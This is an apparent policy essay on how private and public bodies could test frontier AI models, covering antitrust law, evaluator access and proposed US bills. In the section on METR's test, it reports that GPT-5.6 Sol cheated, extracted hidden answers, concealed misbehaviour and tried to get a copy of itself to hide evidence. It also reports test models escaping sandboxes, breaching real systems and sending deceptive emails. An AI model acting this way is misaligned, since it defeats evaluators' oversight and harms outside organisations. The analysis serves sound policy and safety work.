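Graham Steele is a former Treasury official who writes for the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (2026), he accepts that self-regulatory organisations could help regulate AI but insists they can never be the whole system. He also fears that rushed rules could lock in the advantages of a few large companies and their investors at the public's expense.

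FINRA, a private financial regulator, failed to stop R. Allen Stanford's group from selling investors about $7 billion in fraudulent certificates of deposit. A review that FINRA commissioned in 2009 found that at least five sources had warned it between 2003 and 2005 of a possible fraud. A testing body could likewise receive a warning about a dangerous model and decide that the matter is outside its remit.

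The SEC did no better in that case. Its own inspector general reported in 2010 that its staff had suspected Stanford since 1997. So making the testing body a public agency would not have been enough by itself. But Steele is right that the body should not be the only protection, because a second regulator with its own powers has a chance to act when the first does not.

Other critics want stronger public rules. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* reports that Senator Bernie Sanders called for binding international rules instead of voluntary industry standards. Khan argues that product liability, consumer protection and criminal law already apply to AI companies. She wants enforcers to use those laws, and asks Congress to consider mandatory testing, independent supervision and breaking up the largest companies.

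Supporters of the private model have a partial answer. *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI* argues that technology companies already influence policy through opaque lobbying, and that a supervised body would replace this with a formal public process. But companies could keep lobbying while also using the formal process. Covino's *A High Voltage Vision to Regulate AI* is more cautious, recommending a technically competent oversight agency and a formal role for civil society. A charter can address most of Steele's concern by stating that testing does not replace other laws and that passing a test gives a developer no immunity from lawsuits.

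### Cohere's charge of a cartel

Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accuses the leading American labs of forming a cartel in the name of safety. A cartel is a group of competitors that limits competition among its members or keeps others out. Gomez accepts that AI needs rules but, according to CNA, disputes who should write them and whom they should protect.

The charge fits SAFA's reported design closely. Three companies would decide which models need testing, what the tests measure and which auditors may check the results. All three can spread the cost of testing over large revenues. Even if they believed every requirement was necessary, they could still write rules that no small rival could afford to follow.

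Cohere has its own commercial interest. It sells models that customers run on their own computers, which appeals to governments and companies that do not want to depend on American labs. It has agreed to merge with Germany's Aleph Alpha in a deal that values the combined company at about $20 billion, according to Observer's *Inside Cohere’s $20 Billion Sovereignty Bet, With Co-Founder Nick Frosst* (2026). Cohere also reported a "huge number of inbounds" from potential customers after the June restrictions on Anthropic. Gomez described the choice as "sovereign AI or digital serfdom" in *Cohere CEO on G7 leaders’ choice* (2026).

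He may be right despite his commercial interest. A charter could address much of his criticism by having the oversight agency set the threshold for testing, exempting less capable models, and charging fees in proportion to revenue. SAFA has announced none of these protections. Even with them, compliance would take up a larger share of staff time at a small company than at a large one.

### When safety agreements break antitrust law

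The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A developer can decide alone to delay a model for safety tests. If three competitors agree to delay their models, customers may have fewer new products to choose from, and anyone their agreement unlawfully harms can sue for three times the damage.

Altman has said the industry wants to coordinate and "make sure we have enough time to do this safely". That motive might not protect an agreement to coordinate from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids led to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the law does not let competitors decide that competition itself is harmful.

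Agreements on common test methods are usually less risky, because courts weigh the benefits of a standard against the harm to competition. But companies can also use a standard to shut out competitors. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit packed a meeting of a private fire-safety association with about 230 new members to defeat a proposal to approve plastic conduit. It lost by four votes, and the Supreme Court refused to exempt the steel makers' campaign from antitrust law. Developers of closed models could vote for a requirement that open models cannot meet.

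*Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963) explains how far a law on self-regulation protects the regulator. Harold Silver, a Texas securities dealer outside the exchange, used private telephone lines to trade with its members. The exchange ordered them to cut the lines and would not tell him why. A joint refusal to deal with a competitor would ordinarily violate antitrust law, but the exchange argued that federal law required it to supervise its members.

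The Supreme Court held that the securities law displaced antitrust law only where necessary to make the securities law work. The exchange did not need to punish Silver without notice, reasons or a hearing, so it was not exempt from antitrust law. But in *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Court let the exchange fix its members' commissions because the SEC had authority over the rates and was actively reviewing them.

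SAFA would start in a weaker position than the exchange, because no statute requires it to regulate anyone. Congress could give a chartered body a narrow exemption.

| Agreement among developers | Likely position without a charter | What a charter could allow |
|---|---|---|
| Common test methods | Usually lawful if fair to outsiders | An exemption once the agency approves them |
| A threshold that decides which models need tests | Risky if it mainly burdens rivals | The agency sets the threshold |
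| Sharing reports of safety failures | Usually lawful without commercial details | An exemption for recorded meetings with an official present |
| A joint delay before release | Very risky | An exemption if the law or the agency fixes the length |
| Prices, customers or employees' pay | Illegal | No exemption |

The exemption should expire unless Congress renews it, and it should not cover a developer that misleads the agency. A company that loses access to the market should receive notice, reasons and a prompt hearing, which Silver did not get.

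Thomas proposes a temporary route that needs no new law. Under the Defense Production Act, the president could sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers and protect them from antitrust liability. The body could then submit its test guidelines to CAISI, and federal departments could buy only from companies that followed them. The Act requires the attorney general to find that no agreement less harmful to competition would serve the purpose, so officials would at least have to examine the terms.

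Gomez thinks Amodei's request to loosen antitrust law should raise red flags (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026, *Silicon Valley shouldn't self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says*). Khan opposes an exemption too. Their objection is strongest against a general permission to coordinate a slowdown, and much weaker against a 30-day waiting period that Congress writes and applies to everyone.

### Who else needs a say

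Open-weight developers, who publish a model's trained parameters for others to download, have different technical problems from the labs behind SAFA. They cannot monitor every user or withdraw a model later. If only closed developers write the rules, those developers may require controls that no open model can have, without considering whether another safeguard would work.

In July, 235 companies signed a letter supporting open weights (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). The signatories argued that closed models are not inherently safe, because they can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. BetaKit's *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI* reports that Google and OpenAI signed but Anthropic did not. Google and OpenAI may therefore be willing to accommodate open models, but they still earn much of their AI revenue from closed ones.

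Thomas would exclude companies that deploy open-weight models from the body and have the agency regulate them directly. This keeps rivals from writing those companies' rules, but it also means the people designing the tests hear less from those who know these models best. An open-weight developer should have a seat on the technical committee even if the agency makes the final rules.

Business users need a say because sudden restrictions disrupt their work. In June, Anthropic's customers lost access to two models within hours of the Commerce Department's order, and the department did not lift its controls until June 30. A bank or hospital on the board could have asked for a transition plan that kept essential services running, except where the danger was immediate.

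The Council on Foreign Relations warns that the public would not trust a body that tests only for what companies and security agencies fear and ignores jobs, privacy and inequality. A testing body cannot settle all of these issues, but public representatives could ask for relevant tests, such as how a model handles private data. They would need paid technical staff to avoid NERC's problem of having too few electricity users as members.

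Whether to give allied governments a vote is a harder question. Thomas would deny foreign companies votes because their staff cannot get American security clearances and because they should not write rules that US courts enforce. Those reasons apply less to a close ally's government, which may already share intelligence with the United States. Britain's AI Security Institute also has experience testing the leading models.

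Twenty-one countries and the EU called on September 22 for international oversight of frontier AI, according to Stan. A charter could give allied testing institutes observer seats and access to results that affect their countries. For the longer term, Thomas supports an idea from a Google policy paper that each country test its own companies' models and accept the others' approvals. Allies that can't see the American results would have little reason to accept them, and developers could have to repeat similar tests in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo.

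## Getting access to models and testing them

A testing body's board can decide which dangers to look for, but the staff still have to get access to the model and run tests that produce a meaningful result. The steps below follow a hypothetical model from when its developer finishes training it until an agency decides whether it can go on sale.

### One model, step by step

| Step | What a private body needs | What can supply it |
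|---|---|---|
| Notice | To learn that the model exists | A contract for members, a charter for everyone else |
| Access to the model | A connection to it, or a copy | A contract while the developer is willing, a charter if it isn't |
| Access to internal records | Entry to the developer's systems | The same |
| Ordinary tests | Experts, computing power and secret questions | Money |
| Tests that use weapons secrets | Clearances and classified facts | Only the government |
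| Report | A right to publish | A contract, if the developer gives up its veto, or a charter |
| Developer's reply | A duty to answer each finding | A contract or a charter |
| Decision to block the release | Legal power over the market | Only the government |

The developer first has to tell the body about the model. A contract can set when this happens, such as at the start of a large training run, but it binds only the companies that sign. In November 2026, ten AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere, backed the Paris call for AI safety and security, a declaration that commits them to allow some independent testing. Google and Meta had not signed, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, and it was unclear how anyone would enforce the promises.

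Evaluators can have several levels of access to a model. Through the public interface, they can test how well the safeguards work by sending the model questions and reading its answers, as any customer can. Testing a version without safeguards shows what an attacker could get after defeating them. The model's raw reasoning, the text it writes before it answers, can reveal a plan that the answer leaves out. With the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, evaluators can run the model on separate computers and retrain it to bring out abilities that ordinary questions miss. Internal records show how the company's own staff use the model and what has already gone wrong.

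For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave the evaluation non-profit METR online access to the final model, a version without safeguards, and the raw reasoning. METR (2026) also received a technical setup guide and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire about risk. This access is generous by current standards, but questions sent this way pass through the developer's servers, so the developer could record them and train its next model on them. A contract can forbid that, though the evaluator would have trouble checking whether the developer complied.

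Rivals can arrange some testing by contract alone. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) reported that in September 2026 the two companies were negotiating a binding agreement to look for flaws in each other's models without keeping the data. The agreement would cover only models already on sale, so it could not prevent a dangerous release. Amodei went further that month, promising outside evaluators "permanent, employee-level access", as quoted by ETV Bharat, and OpenAI indicated that it would support something similar. Companies usually grant access one release at a time, under a non-disclosure agreement, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

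The testing body can then start its tests. To test a model's hacking ability, evaluators typically put the version without safeguards in a sandbox, an isolated network built to resemble a company's, and ask it to steal a file. They record how far it gets, then try the release version to see whether it refuses.

Biological tests rely more on written questions, because an experiment with a real pathogen would be dangerous. The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about fixing problems in virus research, with photographs and microscope images. Another set has about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats and follows the stages an attacker would have to go through. Both received money from the AI Safety Fund, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025). A high score shows that a model has knowledge an expert would use, but not that a beginner could follow its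 advice in a laboratory.

To test for deception, evaluators can give the model a chance to break a rule and compare what it did with its own account. METR noted that Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour. OpenAI shared incidents with METR, including some in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence. An evaluator who could only query the model would not have known about these incidents.

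The body then writes its report, which the developer may be able to censor. METR needed approval from OpenAI's legal and communications teams before it could publish. METR and OpenAI informally understood that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and METR did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat its evaluation as "robust formal oversight". A charter could give the developer a few days to remove trade secrets and have the oversight agency settle disputes about what counts as one.

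After testers report their findings, the developer should say what it will change. Stephen Casper and colleagues examined 449 evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026 for the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* and identified 179 findings of significant risk. For 154 of these, or 86%, the company had not publicly documented a specific and proportionate response, such as a new safeguard that it linked to the finding. Some developers presumably fixed problems without announcing it, so the share of findings they ignored is probably lower, but outsiders cannot check unannounced fixes. A contract could already require developers to reply in writing to each finding, which would take little work.

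Finally, the body sends its report and the developer's reply to the oversight agency, since courts are unlikely to let a private body block a release by itself. Governments have rarely acted on outside tests so far. Casper and colleagues found that policymakers had taken up 40 of 211 adverse findings, and only one of those cases involved binding action.

### Classified findings and spies

An AI testing body would soon produce information that is itself a national security asset. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that no FINRA examination has ever done so.

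Suppose a model answers a question about a chemical weapon, and the answer can only be checked against a classified file. If an evaluator confirms that the answer is correct, the confirmation has to be classified too, because it reveals what is in the file. The developer's engineers then have to fix the model without being allowed to read what the evaluator found.

A national laboratory could run the classified questions and give the body an unclassified instruction, such as requiring that the model refuse a whole category of requests. The developer would also need a few engineers with security clearances to check that the repair worked. The body would therefore rely on the government even if its charter makes it independent. An administration that disliked the body's findings could delay its staff's clearances.

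The Council on Foreign Relations warns that the body could become an intelligence unit without the intelligence agencies' protections if it works too closely with the security agencies, but that if it avoids secret information, it could miss a capability that an adversary discovers first.

The body would also have access to unreleased models from every leading developer, which would make it one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. In April 2026, Anthropic investigated a report that an unauthorised group had reached its restricted Mythos model through a vendor's systems. *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI* (Jungco, 2026) reported that this happened days after the model's limited release. The testing body's connection to each developer could be a similar weak point.

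Keeping the weights at the developer reduces this risk. Evaluators could work in a locked room at the developer's data centre, on machines that only the body controls, so the developer could not read the questions. A contract could provide for such a room, but someone would have to pay for one at each developer and inspect it regularly.

### What a test result means

METR's attempt to measure GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how uncertain a careful test can be. Its main measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR measures length by how long the task takes a skilled person. In simplified form, it fits a curve to the results:

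*P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)*

Here *P(t)* is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person *t* hours, *h* is the time horizon (the task length at which that chance is one half), and *b* is how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer.

METR caught Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate of *h* depended almost entirely on how METR counted the cheating attempts.

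| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can reliably measure |

Suppose a model tries a long task ten times, succeeding honestly three times, failing honestly three times and cheating four times. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the evaluator discards those attempts, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The longest tasks largely determine where the curve falls to one half, so scoring them differently changes *h* a lot. When METR discarded the cheating attempts, it had no data left for several of the most informative long tasks, so the upper limit reached 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

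The 11.3-hour figure put Sol roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR did not consider any of the figures robust. It still concluded, from the long-term trend and from other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied, that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. The conclusion was reasonable, but the independent evaluation relied partly on the developer's own data.

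A result like this would make a legal limit set in hours hard to apply. If the limit were 50 hours, Sol would be under it by METR's standard method and over it by either alternative, and the developer's lawyers would argue for the standard method. The body should publish its rule on cheating before the test starts. It should also report the other estimates, because a model that cheats on a test may still be able to do the task.

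Models may also recognise a test and behave better during it. METR saw Sol reasoning about its test environment. METR found Sol's open misbehaviour partly reassuring, because OpenAI had detected and reported it. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection. METR therefore considers a traditional pre-release test inadequate for this question and wants evaluators to have deep access to a developer's internal systems. With that access, the body would compare a model's behaviour in tests with the logs of its ordinary work for the developer's staff.

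Tests also stop being useful for comparing leading models once they all score near the maximum. The Council on Foreign Relations adds that published results often lack a stated margin of error, and that a certificate from one day means little for a system that keeps changing. A model could pass in March and become considerably more dangerous in April because its developer gave it new tools. The charter should therefore require a new test after any substantial change, even if the model keeps its name.

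### What a 30-day window misses

Suppose a developer finishes a model in January, lets its staff start using it on February 1, and puts it on sale on June 1. A review that starts 30 days before release begins on May 2. By then the model may have spent three months writing the company's code and running its experiments without any outside review.

The window is also short for the work involved. If the agency needs the last ten days to decide, the body has 20 days to connect to the model, run its tests, have a second team repeat some of them and get the developer's reply. A result as confusing as Sol's could use up most of that time.

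Permanent access would largely solve both problems. Evaluators could begin when the company's staff first use the model and finish most of their tests before the formal review. They could also read incident reports as staff file them. A contract can provide this access, but a developer has the strongest reason to end the contract when evaluators are about to find something serious, and a charter would prevent the developer from ending access that way.

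With permanent access, a shared body's evaluators who worked inside OpenAI in March and Google in April would learn both companies' plans. The body would need a separate team for each developer and a long waiting period before anyone moved between teams, which is difficult when few people can do the work.

### Tests that reached real systems

In the summer of 2026, developers and testers disclosed several cases in which models under evaluation attacked real targets. The cases had different causes, though people often describe them all as escapes.

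According to IBM, OpenAI's models used a previously unknown software flaw to escape an internal test, then moved through OpenAI's research systems and broke into Hugging Face.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models reached the internet while working in or with an outside contractor's test environment, then gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. Two of the three organisations had not noticed, according to Chan's *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (2026). The cause was a configuration mistake at Irregular, a Tel Aviv company that runs security tests for several developers. Meta disclosed a similar case on August 6. ComplexDiscovery links Irregular's environments to both disclosures and to a separate incident with OpenAI models.

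The British AI Security Institute deliberately gave models internet access, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains. Mythos 5 then invented online identities, planted malicious code in a real software project and sent deceptive emails to real developers, according to The Record. The institute said these attempts failed, and it found no resulting harm.

The model ran without its cyber safeguards in both Irregular's tests of Claude and the British test. A test version can therefore be more dangerous than the product released to the public. The incidents also suggest that public testers are not automatically safer than private ones, since a private contractor and a government institute both let a model act against real people.

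The Next Web (2026) called using one contractor a "single point of failure". It overstated the case by counting the Hugging Face breach, which The Record treats as separate from Irregular's mistakes. But even without that breach, three leading developers had trouble at the same contractor within a few months.

These incidents suggest that SAFA's planned certificate for auditors should cover a tester's equipment as well as expertise. Before each test, an engineer could try to reach the internet from inside the sandbox. Someone who can cut the connection should watch while the model works. If a test needs websites, the tester can build copies. A tester should also have to tell affected organisations promptly, because they may not discover the intrusion themselves.

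A checklist would probably have caught a wrong setting, but it could not have caught the unknown flaw that OpenAI's models used. The most capable models need a second barrier, such as machines with no physical connection to any outside network.

Developers could demand most of these precautions in their contracts with testers. The organisations that the models broke into had no such contract, so they could not demand them. A charter could protect such organisations by requiring testers to carry insurance for damage to outsiders.

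If only a few contractors are licensed to test models, suspending one could leave several developers without pre-release tests at once. The body would then have to delay those developers' models or allow their release untested. It could avoid this by keeping a small testing team of its own and limiting each contractor's share of the work.

### What the Frontier Model Forum already coordinates

A mistake by one tester is a useful warning to the others, but companies have good reason to keep their mistakes quiet. The Frontier Model Forum already gives some of them a confidential way to share warnings. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and its board has one employee from each.

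In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed to share information about weaknesses in their models, attempts to break into or manipulate them, and dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons. The Forum's *Progress Update* reported in February 2026 that they had exchanged collections of jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) and better safety procedures. The update gives no numbers or examples, so outsiders cannot judge how much the sharing has helped.

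The Forum also writes guidance on how to test models and how much to reveal afterwards. For biological tests, its members suggest publishing some results, sharing others only with trusted experts and keeping the rest private. A testing body could divide its results the same way. The Forum helps pay for research through the AI Safety Fund, which it supports and now manages. The fund awarded $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in its second, according to the Frontier Model Forum.

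None of the Forum's listed programmes involves testing a member's model or deciding whether it is safe to release. The Forum is also small, with operating revenue of $3 million in its 2025 financial year. Meta is a member even though it rejects industry-wide coordination on standards, which suggests it objects less to sharing warnings than to following common rules.

The Forum hopes to extend its sharing to other frontier developers, but it may have competition. In August 2026 an alliance of more than 120 technology organisations convened by Nvidia proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* reports that SAFE would collect confidential accounts of security incidents and near misses, notify affected organisations and publish advice. No single company could control SAFE's findings.

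A testing body should probably let a separate organisation collect near-miss reports, because companies will be less willing to admit a near miss to a body that can use it against them. American pilots report many of their mistakes to NASA instead of the aviation regulator for much the same reason. But a charter should require developers to report serious incidents to the testing body, whether or not they have told anyone else.

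### Pay, computing power and staff

The Associated Press and Transformer estimate that the British institute has between just under $60 million and about $80 million a year, compared with CAISI's $10 million. Current figures for METR are harder to establish.

At Thomas's benchmark of $1 million a year per engineer, CAISI's whole budget would pay for ten engineers, with nothing left for computers. The British budget would pay for between 60 and 80. CAISI can hire more than ten people because federal salaries are far lower, but those salaries also make it easy for developers to hire its staff away. In October the White House also planned to move three of the centre's senior officials into its own offices, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

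Private testers can raise money much faster. Irregular raised $80 million in a single funding round in September 2025, eight times CAISI's annual budget. But its investors presumably expect it to win more business from the developers it tests, which would give it a reason to please them. Gujarat's factory auditors had a similar reason to please their clients.

Britain's experience suggests that a government body can also do this work, since OpenAI and Anthropic both credited its government institute with finding weaknesses in their latest models. A private body would still have a practical advantage in the United States, because it could pay market salaries without waiting for Congress to change the federal pay rules.

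Neither a private body nor a government agency has a clear advantage in getting computing power. A private body funded by a levy could rent as much as it needed, but three of the biggest sellers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also develop AI models. Paying the market price would at least make it less dependent on their goodwill than accepting free credits would. The government has supercomputers at the national laboratories, where it can also run classified tests, but other scientists compete for time on the machines.

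A private body that offered salaries of $1 million a year would probably recruit some of its first engineers from CAISI. If CAISI, or an agency built from its staff, supervised the body, the supervisor would lose the people who could judge the body's tests. The charter could set aside part of the levy for the agency's technical staff and let the agency pay them nearly as much as the body does.

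## Government testing and registered private evaluators as alternatives

If a chartered body hired away the engineers its supervisor needs, Congress might do better to have the government test models itself instead. Congress could also license several private evaluators and let developers choose among them. The White House has so far preferred a voluntary agreement under which each company hires its own auditor.

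### Four proposals for government testing

Democratic senator Mark Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* would divide the work between two agencies. It would create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board inside NIST. NIST, the Commerce Department, the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency would each choose at least one member. The Commerce secretary would add outside experts, some of whom could work for AI developers, and would sponsor every member for a Top Secret clearance. The board would develop a way to determine which capabilities pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health.

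A developer would have to give the NSA access to a risky model, including its weights, at least 21 days before release. Companies that run critical infrastructure could use a secure government facility to see what the model does to their systems before the public gets it. The NSA would then offer the developer security guidance, which the developer would not have to follow.

A developer that skipped the NSA would have seven days to withdraw its model and give the NSA access. If it didn't do both, it would owe at least $100,000 for each day the model was on the market. In the earlier invented example, fierce competition raised the cost of honest participation to $150 million. At the minimum rate, a developer could sell an unsubmitted model for 1,500 days before its fines reached that amount. The bill sets no maximum fine, so a court could impose more. The larger gap is that the bill gives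 nobody a way to stop a model that the NSA has tested and found dangerous.

The American AI Security Act, from Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler, would give the NSA more power. MeriTalk reports that the agency would have 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension, and that the developer would generally have to carry out its recommendations before releasing the model. The developer would also have to share information about training, its own safety tests and its release plans. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The reviews would focus on hacking and on chemical, biological and radiological weapons, so reviewers might pay little attention to whether a model deceives its developer.

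Under a framework from Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, NIST would set standards, the government and outside organisations would test models continuously, and independent auditors would check that developers follow the standards. *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (Roll Call, 2026) reports a committee aide's view that weapons tests might need national security expertise, while outside testers might be better at checking whether AI agents deceive their operators. This division makes sense, since only the government can supply classified information about weapons, and outside evaluators such as METR already study deception. Cantwell has not settled how the government would enforce the framework.

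Pramila Jayapal, a progressive House Democrat, proposes chartering AI companies rather than a body that tests them. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), a company worth $1 billion or more would need congressional approval to operate. Smaller companies would apply to a new National AI Charter Authority, which would manage federal testing and be funded by charter fees. Before releasing a high-risk system, a company would have to demonstrate the system's safety in an isolated government facility and get federal approval.

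With the fees, the authority would not need money from Congress each year, like the federal office that supervises national banks. The other three proposals do not solve this problem. But every leading developer is worth far more than $1 billion, so Congress would vote on each of them, and again every ten years. A company's chances could depend on its political connections as much as its safety record. The framework would also break up companies, give unions board seats and tax some uses of data, but Congress could adopt the fee-funded tester without these measures.

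### The case for public standards

On September 16, 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations, including Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Future of Life Institute, wrote to the Senate's leaders. They asked for a law under which the government, "not AI companies", sets binding safety standards. They argued that technology companies have repeatedly shown they cannot write their own safety rules, and that AI developers had not been fully open about models that escaped control. They added that when transparency is voluntary, the company decides how much to disclose.

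The history of offshore drilling supports their argument, since regulators waited for an industry standard that turned out not to cover drilling rigs. As the companies have reportedly planned it, SAFA would clearly fail the coalition's test. A chartered body might pass if an agency could rewrite its standards, though some signatories would probably object to letting the industry write the first draft.

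The coalition's argument is about who writes the standards. Its only request about testing in the letter is that audits be mandatory and independent. One signatory, FAR.AI, is a private organisation that tests models. Government standards can therefore be combined with private testing, as they are in Cantwell's framework.

The argument assumes that the government can write good standards and keep them up to date. An agency that hasn't tested a recent model will struggle to say how strong the model's safeguards should be, so it needs its own testers or honest reports from outside testers.

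### Britain's public tester

Britain's AI Security Institute is the best evidence that a government office can test AI models well. The British government founded it in 2023 and recruited experienced people from AI companies, including Geoffrey Irving, who had been a safety researcher at Google DeepMind. In late 2024 it worked with its American counterpart, later renamed CAISI, to test OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release. Both governments published the results. The institute also gives away Inspect, the software it uses to run tests, so smaller evaluators do not have to build their own.

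The institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that it had tested more than 30 models and found ways around the safeguards of every system it attacked. Its experts took about ten minutes to break one model's protections against biological misuse, and more than seven hours to break those of another model released six months later. Safeguards can evidently get much better in a short time. A comparison of two models cannot show whether the institute's work caused the improvement, but developers credit the institute with finding weaknesses they had missed.

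British law does not let the institute demand a model or delay a release. Companies give it access voluntarily, perhaps partly because its findings are useful to them. Its record is therefore good evidence about technical skill, but it provides almost no evidence about the power to compel companies. It also does not prove that the US government could do the same with CAISI's much smaller budget and rapid turnover of directors.

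### Regulatory markets

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark proposed in *Regulatory Markets* (2023), which developed their 2019 paper, that governments set the outcomes they want and license private regulators to achieve them. Every AI company would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator but could choose which one.

For example, a government could set the highest acceptable rate of serious accidents in self-driving cars. One private regulator might require hours of simulated driving, while another might monitor cars on the road. Each would try to meet the target at a lower cost than its competitors, and the government would remove the licence of any regulator that missed it. Officials would only have to count accidents, without knowing the best way to test a car.

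Counting accidents is much less informative when the accidents are rare and catastrophic. Suppose a strict regulator's clients have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a lenient regulator's clients have a 2% chance. After five years, the strict regulator has a 95% chance of a clean record and the lenient one has a 90% chance. The government would probably see two clean records and conclude that the lenient regulator was equally safe but cheaper. It would have to judge the regulators' methods instead, which takes the expertise that the market was supposed to supply.

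### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act (2026), a House bill from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, is the most detailed federal proposal for licensing private evaluators. It would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security, who would license the evaluators, which the bill calls "independent verification organizations."

A developer's duties would increase with its size. Any company that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations would have to publish a report on each new model and notify the government of serious safety incidents within 72 hours. If it also had more than $50 million in revenue and had spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, it would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and hire an auditor each year to check whether it followed the plan. If it had more than $5 billion in revenue and more than $10 billion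 in AI spending, it would also have to retain a licensed evaluator.

If a company's plan called for a weak test and the company ran it, the auditor would report that the company had complied, while the evaluator would have to judge whether the plan was good enough. The evaluator would also review models that the company uses only internally, which a review tied to public release would miss.

The FRONTIER Act would fix several weaknesses of today's voluntary evaluations. A developer would have to give its evaluator timely access to unredacted records, staff and systems, or face a penalty of up to $1 million a day. The evaluator would send its report to the developer and the government at the same time, so the developer could not edit it first, whereas OpenAI's contract allowed OpenAI to do so with METR's report. The developer would have 14 days to explain what it would fix, and the evaluator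 would have another seven to say whether that was enough. The developer would also have to publish a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

If an evaluator found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Commerce secretary within 72 hours. The bill defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The risk must come from a weapon the model helps create, a crime or cyberattack it commits without meaningful supervision, or its escape from human control.

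An evaluator that makes such a finding has three days to notify the secretary, who can suspend the model the same day, without a hearing if the danger is too close to wait for one. This first order lasts up to 45 days. The developer has ten days to request a hearing, and the secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. A final order lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only after a new finding. Breaking an order could cost the developer up to $10 million a day, and a person who wilfully broke one could go to prison for up to ten years.

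Under the bill, no other official, including the president, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If this rule had existed in June 2026, Anthropic could have used it to challenge the export controls. Officials might have answered that they were acting for another reason, such as keeping technology from foreign rivals, and the bill does not clearly prohibit restrictions imposed for such reasons.

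The evaluators could report and recommend, but the Commerce secretary would decide whether to stop a model. That would make the bill much less vulnerable to a private nondelegation challenge than one that let a private body block releases.

However, the bill does not require evaluators to test each model before release, only to report at least every six months. If a developer received a report in January and launched a new model in February, the next scheduled report might not arrive until July. The under secretary could order an extra assessment, and the evaluator would have to issue a warning within seven days of deciding that its last report was no longer valid, but both depend on someone noticing the problem. Under Hassabis's design and the Gottheimer-Lawler bill, by contrast, every frontier model would be checked before the public could use it.

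The bill also asks evaluators to apply a very loose standard, under which safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. One evaluator could decide that faster drug discovery justifies a small chance of an engineered pandemic, and another could decide that it doesn't. Neither decision is purely technical. A company that disliked one evaluator's decision would have good reason to look for an evaluator who would decide differently.

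### Anthropic's draft and the state laws

Anthropic's draft bill is similar, but its emergency power is weaker because the Commerce Department would have to ask a judge to suspend a model. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which relies on a Politico report, adds that developers could pay their evaluators if the payment did not depend on the result. Evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk of a kind listed in the draft.

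Requiring a judge's approval gives the developer more protection from a hasty or political order, but it is slower, since the department would have to persuade a court while the model stayed on the market. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic's interest in limiting the government is understandable, because the federal government had forced it to withdraw its best models four months earlier.

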